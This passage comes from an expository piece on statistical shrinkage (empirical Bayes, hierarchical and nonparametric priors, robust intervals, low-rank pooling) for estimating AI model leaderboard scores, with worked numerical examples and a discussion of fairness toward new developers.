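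Shrinkage moves a typical well-tested model's score from 60 to 59.7, and a typical lightly tested model's score from 50 to 53, which is 3 points too high. Giving more weight to precise scores when estimating the mean, as maximum likelihood does, would move that estimate closer to 60 and overestimate the lightly tested model even more.

The lightly tested models may instead be the stronger ones, perhaps because they are new. Shrinkage might then lower a new model's score from 60 to 57, below an established model that scores 58. With the right target for each group, the new model would stay ahead. So sampling strong models more often tends to overrate the weak ones, while strong new releases with few trials tend to be underrated, and both can happen on the same leaderboard.

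### Simple checks

Plotting scores against release date, developer, model size and number of trials will reveal many of these problems. For the number of trials, Chen plots each estimate against its standard error and draws a smooth curve through the points. Estimates with larger standard errors should be more spread out, but the curve should be flat. A clear slope means that the estimates shouldn't all be shrunk toward the same target.

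A large difference between groups of models can go undetected on a small leaderboard. If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the gap between the averages of two groups of ten models has a standard error of 2.7 points. A true gap of 5 points would often fail to reach significance, so the lack of a visible pattern is weak evidence that the models are exchangeable.

Model families also need care, since twenty versions of one model are closer to one data point than to twenty. A good test is to leave out one family at a time, refit the prior, and see how much the other estimates change. Bakshi and colleagues similarly resampled whole families to measure the uncertainty in their results, and got wider intervals than they did by resampling votes or pairs of models.

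The most direct check of a shrinkage method is to see how well it predicts new results. An analyst can split the questions at random into two halves, keeping related questions together, and fit the method to the scores on one half. The analyst then compares its predictions with the scores on the other half, after subtracting any difference in difficulty that affects all the models. Repeating this with many random splits makes the results more stable.

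The errors should be averaged separately for each developer, release period and range of trials, and for the models that ranked highest on the first half, because the overall average can be small even when the errors within groups are large. In the example with rising skill, the newest models would score above their predictions and the oldest below, so their errors would cancel. In the example with two clusters, most of the error would be among the highest and lowest scorers in each half.

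Chen adapts a method called the coupled bootstrap for cases where only scores and standard errors are available. In its simplest form, the method draws random noise with a standard deviation equal to the score's standard error, then adds the noise to the score to make one copy and subtracts it to make another. If the original error follows a bell curve, the two copies have independent errors, each with twice the original variance, as if each copy came from a different half of the questions.

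None of these splits can detect selective submission if the developer chose the variant using the whole benchmark. The lucky variant did well on both halves, so its score on the second half will seem to confirm its score on the first. Detecting the selection requires questions or votes that the developer didn't use to choose the variant.

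## Shrinkage methods for mixed populations of models

If such checks show that one target and one bell curve don't suit every model, an analyst can give models different targets, add levels to the prior, let the prior take any shape, or limit how far each estimate moves. These methods need weaker assumptions than standard shrinkage, but most require estimating more quantities, often from only a few dozen models.

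### Predictions as targets

Standard shrinkage treats the models' skills as exchangeable. With a regression target, only the residuals have to be exchangeable, meaning the gaps between each model's skill and a prediction of it. The prediction can use release date, size, developer or scores on other benchmarks. If mᵢ is the prediction for model i and A is the variance of skills around their predictions, the estimate has the same form that Fogliato and colleagues used for benchmark topics:

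θ̂ᵢ = mᵢ + A/(A + v) × (Xᵢ − mᵢ).

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot used a version with linear predictions in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from census data.

In the earlier outlier example, a new model scored 70 with a standard error of 5 points, and shrinkage toward the group mean lowered its estimate to 55. The table shows how that estimate changes if a regression on computing power predicts a higher value for the model.

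| Target | Standard deviation of skill around target | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean of 50 | 3 | 55.3 | 50 to 60 |
| Prediction of 68 | 3 | 68.5 | 63 to 74 |
| Prediction of 68, less certain | 6.7 | 69.3 | 61 to 77 |
| Prediction of 60 | 3 | 62.6 | 58 to 68 |

The third row is the most realistic if the new model used ten times as much computing power as the others, because the regression then has to extrapolate. The extra uncertainty widens the interval but hardly changes the estimate, since the score and the prediction nearly agree. The last row shows how much the estimate depends on the prediction, which gets 74% of the weight with this much noise and a standard deviation of 3.

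A regression target can also correct for release dates. In the earlier example where typical skill rose from 50 to 70 over two years, shrinking every score toward the overall mean gives an expected squared error of about 15.7 per model. If we know the trend, shrinking toward it instead lowers the error to 6.6.

In practice we have to estimate the trend, which adds error. A linear regression with d coefficients, fitted to n models, has a squared error of roughly (A + v)d/n. The prediction gets a weight of v/(A + v), so the regression adds about

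v²/(A + v) × d/n

to the expected squared error of each estimate. In the release-date example this is 18.4 × d/n. With 20 models, two coefficients would add about 1.8, but ten would add at least 9.2 and wipe out the gain. Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*, prove that for large groups no method can improve on this cost by more than a constant factor.

Their own method accepts predictions from any source, including machine learning. It splits the group at random into two halves and fits the predictor to the first half. It then predicts the scores in the second half, estimates A from the errors, as Fogliato and colleagues did, and shrinks those scores toward their predictions. The two halves then swap roles.

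This estimate of A includes the predictor's own errors, so a bad predictor gets little weight. If the noise is normal with equal variance and each half has at least five members, Ignatiadis and Wager prove that the method has lower total expected error than the raw scores for any set of true values, even if the predictor is useless. On a leaderboard, it would make sense to keep each family of models in one half. Otherwise the predictor could do well by using scores from related models in the other half, and the estimate of A would be too small for a model from a new family.

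Ignatiadis and Wager tested the method on crime rates in 2,118 US communities. They sampled 200 or 500 residents from each community's records and estimated the community's full crime rate, using 74 facts about each community as predictors. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by a million.

| Method | 200 residents | 500 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 223.9 | 92.2 |
| Prediction alone | 398.0 | 370.2 |
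| Shrinkage toward the overall mean | 184.2 | 85.6 |
| Shrinkage toward the prediction | 152.0 | 78.5 |

On its own, the predictor did much worse than the raw rates, but shrinking toward it still worked better than shrinking toward the overall mean. A test on film ratings shows why. Films tagged as both horror and science fiction tend to get low ratings. For those with few ratings, shrinking toward the overall mean raised most scores, while shrinking toward the regression target lowered them.

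Both tests had thousands of training cases, many more than most leaderboards have, so a leaderboard regression should use only a few predictors. Model size alone would help moderately. If it explains 40% of the variance in skill, as *AI Cartography* found for scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the residuals still have 77% of the original standard deviation.

### Families within a population

A hierarchical prior treats families as draws from a population and models as draws from their family. It assumes that families are exchangeable with one another and that models are exchangeable within a family. Let τ_F² be the variance between families and τ_W² the variance of skill within a family. For a family of n models whose scores average X̄_F, the estimated family mean is

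F̂ = μ + B_F(X̄_F − μ), with B_F = τ_F² / (τ_F² + (τ_W² + v)/n).

Each model's score then shrinks toward its own family's estimate:

θ̂ᵢ = F̂ + B_W(Xᵢ − F̂), with B_W = τ_W² / (τ_W² + v).

Suppose the population mean is 60, τ_F² is 36, τ_W² is 9 and v is 25. One family of five models averages 70, so its estimated mean is 68.4. A member that scored 74 gets an estimate of 69.9, and a member that scored 66 gets 67.8. A single-level prior would give them 69.0 and 63.9, because it ignores the family's high average, which is good evidence that the lower scorer was unlucky.

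If all families are the same size, we can estimate the variances by subtraction, as in golf. Suppose the scores within families have a variance of 34 and the family averages have a variance of 42.8. Then τ_W² is 34 − 25 = 9, and τ_F² is 42.8 − 34/5 = 36.

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's package, fits multilevel priors by sampling from the posterior. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compare two models on two subject areas with two benchmarks each. On the log-odds scale, the value for each benchmark is the value for its subject area plus a random deviation. Subject-area values vary in the same way around the model's value, and model values vary around an overall mean. The standard deviation at each level has its own prior, so the data help determine how far estimates at that level shrink toward the level above. Luettgau and colleagues mention model families as another possible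 source of variation, but none of their three worked examples includes a family level.

A family level needs a carefully chosen prior. In the two-model example, the prior gives only a 5% chance to a standard deviation above 0.2 in log-odds, which is about 5 percentage points at 60% accuracy. Yet in another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. The narrow prior did little harm there because each subject area had more than a thousand questions. On a 100-question test, the same prior at the family level could pull the estimates for strong and weak families much too close together.

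*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* offers some evidence for this approach, comparing hierarchical models with ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. But stable estimates can still be inaccurate, since a strong prior makes estimates stable even when it is wrong. NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways to check their assumptions, and that these checks can also reveal problems in a benchmark's design.

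The variance between families is the hardest part to estimate, because each family provides only one draw. Suppose a leaderboard has five families and so many questions and models that we know each family's mean exactly. If the estimated standard deviation between families is 6 points, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 3.6 to 17.2. With 12 families, it runs from 4.2 to 10.2. Adding questions or versions of the same models can't narrow these intervals. A full Bayesian analysis at least averages over the possible values, while the formulas above treat one estimate as exact.

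Agent leaderboards have the same problem with scaffolds. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed nine benchmarks that each used only two or three scaffolds. That was too few to estimate the scaffold-related variances precisely from one benchmark, so they also fitted all nine together, linked by shared models and scaffolds. They warn that a hierarchical prior will produce an estimate even where the data contain no relevant comparison. Across the benchmarks they studied, unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097 if the scaffolds stayed the same. If the goal is to rank models across a wide range of agent tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

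### Priors of any shape

When nobody knows which models belong together, a nonparametric prior can let clusters emerge from the data. It still assumes that the models are exchangeable, but not that their skill is normally distributed.

The usual method starts with a fine grid of possible skills and gives each point equal weight. For each model, it calculates the probability that the model's skill is at each grid point, given its score and the current weights. It averages these probabilities over all the models to get new weights, and repeats until the weights stop changing. The final weights are the prior that makes the observed scores most probable. Each model's skill estimate is the average of the grid points, weighted by that model's probabilities.

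In the earlier example with clusters at 40 and 80, this method should give nearly the right answer without any labels.

This flexibility adds error that grows slowly with the number of models, n. Polyanskiy and Wu compare empirical Bayes with an analyst who knows the true prior. If the prior is a bell curve with an unknown mean and variance, the extra squared error, added up over all the models, stays bounded as n grows. If the prior can have any shape within a fixed range, the extra error must grow at least as fast as (log n / log log n)². The best method known when they wrote guarantees growth no faster than (log n)⁵. In both cases, the extra error per model approaches zero. If the range has no limit, though, empirical Bayes may be barely more accurate than the raw scores.

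These results don't give a minimum number of models. For a rough guide, we can ask how many scores it takes to tell two equal clusters from a single bell curve. Two clusters reduce the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, by

2a⁴/(1 + a²)²,

where a is half the distance between the clusters, in standard deviations of the scores within each one. The standard error of the kurtosis is about √(24/n). For the reduction to reach two standard errors takes about 60 models if the clusters are four standard deviations apart, 100 if they are three apart, and nearly 400 if they are two apart. The clusters at 40 and 80 are almost nine apart, so a plot of a dozen scores would reveal them. Subtler structure is out of reach for most leaderboards.

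Estimates for the leaders depend on the sparse upper tail, so they need even more data. With only 11 models, the prior would probably have a small peak near 70 for the model that scored 70 in the outlier example, and that model's estimate would barely shrink. This would be a mistake if the model was lucky rather than exceptional, and there are too few scores to distinguish the two cases.

### Protecting individual models

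Another approach keeps the simple prior but caps how far it can move any score. Efron and Morris proposed these limited-translation rules in the early 1970s. Such a rule uses the ordinary shrunken estimate unless it is more than D standard errors from the raw score. In that case, the rule moves the score only D standard errors toward the shrunken estimate.

With D = 1, the model that scored 70 gets an estimate of 65 instead of 55. In the baseball test, the same cap would give Roberto Clemente an estimate of .334 instead of .294, much closer to the .346 he went on to bat.

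If we treat the target and the shrinkage factor as fixed, the cap keeps every model's expected squared error at or below v(1 + D²), which is twice the noise variance when D is 1. Without a cap, the error for an extreme outlier has no upper limit.

The cap costs little if the bell-curve prior is right after all. In that case, a cap at D gives up a share

2[(1 + c²)(1 − Φ(c)) − cφ(c)], with c = D/√(1 − B),

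of the reduction in squared error from shrinkage. With B at 0.26 and D at 1, that is about 10%, and it is never more than 15% when D is 1. But most of the loss falls on models with extreme scores, so the cap weakens the correction for the winner's curse. If the model that scored 70 was simply lucky, 65 is much too high.

A related problem is how to use past results to estimate the skill of one new model. The James–Stein guarantee doesn't help here, because it doesn't cover a single estimate. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, study this problem for companies that run many experiments on their products. If the new result has variance V, and a past result has variance W and differs from the new target by a true amount ε, the best weight for the past result is

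V / (V + W + ε²).

Suppose we estimate a new model's skill with a weighted average of its own score, which has a noise variance of 25, and its predecessor's score, which has a noise variance of 1. If their true skills differ by 3 points, the predecessor's score should get 71% of the weight, which reduces the expected squared error from 25 to about 7. If they differ by 10 points, the same weight raises the error to about 54, more than twice that of the new model's score alone.

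Nobody knows ε in advance, so Zhang and colleagues consider ways to estimate it. With many past results, errors in opposite directions can cancel, although weights tuned to make them cancel tend to overfit. This is less promising for AI models, because most predecessors are worse than their successors, so the errors would mostly have the same sign. Another of their methods uses past results only when a test indicates low bias. In the example, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so such a test could establish very little about the bias.

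Shrinkage can also make confidence intervals too narrow. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96√(Bv) on either side of the shrunken estimate, which assumes a normal prior. If skills have the estimated variance but are not normally distributed, coverage averaged over all the models can be lower than 95%. The worst-case average coverage is about 90% when B is 0.26 and approaches 74% as B approaches zero.

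*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2022) gives a method that widens the intervals just enough to prevent this. If a model's skill is δ away from the target, its estimate has a bias of −(1 − B)δ and a noise standard deviation of B√v. The squared ratio of bias to noise standard deviation averages (1 − B)/B over the models, whatever the shape of the prior. Among the distributions of this squared ratio with that average, the method finds the one that would make the intervals miss most often. It then widens the intervals until they miss only 5% of the time even under that distribution. When shrinkage is strong, the worst case has most models exactly at the target and a few far away.

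For the model that scored 70, the half-width of the robust interval is about 7.7 points, up from 5.0 and still less than the 9.8 for the raw score. But coverage is guaranteed only on average over the whole group, not for each model. The robust interval around 55.3 runs from about 48 to 63, so it would miss a true skill of 68. An outlier needs a better target or a cap on shrinkage, because a wider interval may still miss the true skill if it is centered on the wrong value.

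### Borrowing from other tasks

Many leaderboards report separate rankings for coding, math, writing and other tasks. These rankings are noisy when each task has few votes, but a single ranking for all tasks hides real differences. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) look for a compromise. They put the skills in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and assume that the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying abilities explain every entry. For example, reasoning might matter a lot for math and only a little for creative writing.

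This assumption reduces the number of quantities to estimate. With ten tasks and 30 models, separate Bradley–Terry fits require estimating 290 scores, since only differences within a task matter. A table of rank 3 has only 108 free values.

The method divides the votes into three parts. It uses the first for a rough fit that penalizes complicated tables and shows how the tasks relate to one another. It uses the second to re-estimate each model's underlying abilities, allowing for the strength of its opponents, and the third to re-estimate how much each ability matters for each task. Li and colleagues then get rank intervals by estimating the gaps between models and allowing for correlations among those estimates.

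Their guarantees assume that the votes cover tasks and pairs of models fairly evenly, that skills stay within a fixed range, and that no small group of tasks or models dominates the underlying abilities. The intervals also assume that the analyst knows how the site chose each task and pair. Chatbot Arena's votes fit these conditions poorly because the site has shown some models much more often than others.

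Li and colleagues tested the method on 81,150 Arena votes covering ten tasks and the 30 models with the most comparisons. They took random subsets of the votes and measured what share of each task's true top five the method missed, using separate fits to all the votes as the true order.

| Votes used | Top five missed, low-rank method | Top five missed, separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 58% | 65% |
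| 8,115 | 36% | 43% |
| 16,230 | 29% | 33% |
| 40,575 | 22% | 20% |

The low-rank method did better than separate fits with few votes and slightly worse with half of the votes. The comparison favors separate fits, especially in the last row, because the "true" order comes from separate fits to data that include the same votes. But the low-rank method also had an advantage, because Li and colleagues chose its rank of 3 by looking at the full data, which an analyst with only 1,623 votes couldn't do.

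Sharing information also made the rankings more conclusive. With all the votes, the low-rank method could establish whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top ten in 87% of cases across the ten tasks, compared with 61% for separate fits. For math alone, both methods established that it was in the top ten, but the separate fit gave the narrower rank interval. The low-rank method is weaker for models that are unusually good at one task. Such a model may not fit the shared pattern, so the method will move its score on that task toward the score predicted from its other results.

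An earlier method pools the models within a single ranking. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, apply a matrix version of James–Stein to Bradley–Terry scores. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors in the scores, A the covariance matrix of the true values and u the target, the estimate is

(I − R) × raw scores + R × u, with R = Σ(Σ + A)⁻¹,

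where I is the identity matrix. The formula needs whole matrices because the uncertainty about two teams depends on who played whom. American football teams mostly play opponents in their own conference, so a season's results are better evidence about two teams in the same conference than about two in different ones.

Ragain and colleagues found that shrinkage reduced the squared error in predicting win rates by up to 16.8% for the 2016 football season, with 16 games per team, and changed the order of some teams. In basketball, with 82 games per team, the best reduction was 9.1%, and shrinkage did little except pull in one or two extreme teams. The football result depended heavily on how they estimated Σ. Simulating new results from the fitted model gave the 16.8% reduction, while resampling the actual games gave only 0.9%. Many pairs of teams met only once, so resampling couldn't produce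 different results for those games. For baseball, they gave pitchers and batters separate targets, which is a simple way to handle two known groups.

### Whether a score should depend on its maker

A reasonable objection to pooling is that a published score is supposed to report how a model did on a test. It seems unfair for the score to fall because the developer's other models are weak, or because someone else entered twenty poor models and lowered the group mean.

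The objection is strongest for family and developer targets. In the example with a population mean of 60, two models might both score 74, one from a family of five that averages 70 and the other from a family of five that averages 55. Their estimates would be 69.9 and 60.6, a gap of 9.3 points despite identical scores. If these estimates decided a prize, the second developer would have good reason to complain.

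The usual reply is that the raw score measures how a model did on the questions it was given, while the shrunken estimate predicts how it will do on new ones. A leaderboard can publish the raw score with its standard error and put the shrunken estimate beside it, along with the target it was shrunk toward and the weight on that target. Prizes and records can use the raw scores. Someone choosing a model can use the estimates, because if the prior is right, models with the second model's score and family record will average 60.6 on new questions.

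This reply is partly right, but publishing both numbers doesn't make the estimates harmless. Even estimates that are right on average can entrench established developers. People who choose models by the estimates will favor developers with strong records, who then get more users, more money and often more testing. A newcomer's excellent model has its score shrunk toward the results of other newcomers, most strongly at the start, when it has few trials. If evaluators also use the estimates to decide which models to test further, that model may never get the trials that would correct its estimate.

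Developer targets also create bad incentives. A company could release a weak model under another name to protect its family average, or enter several strong variants to raise the estimates for its other models. Release dates are harder to manipulate, and a target that uses only dates treats all new models alike.

More testing reduces the problem. With ten times as many questions, v falls from 25 to 2.5, and the estimates for the two models that scored 74 become 73.0 and 69.9. The gap between them shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.1. Leaderboard operators who use developer targets could therefore give extra questions first to the models whose estimates depend most on their developer's record. They could also leave the developer out of the target, which would treat newcomers more fairly but make predictions somewhat less accurate.
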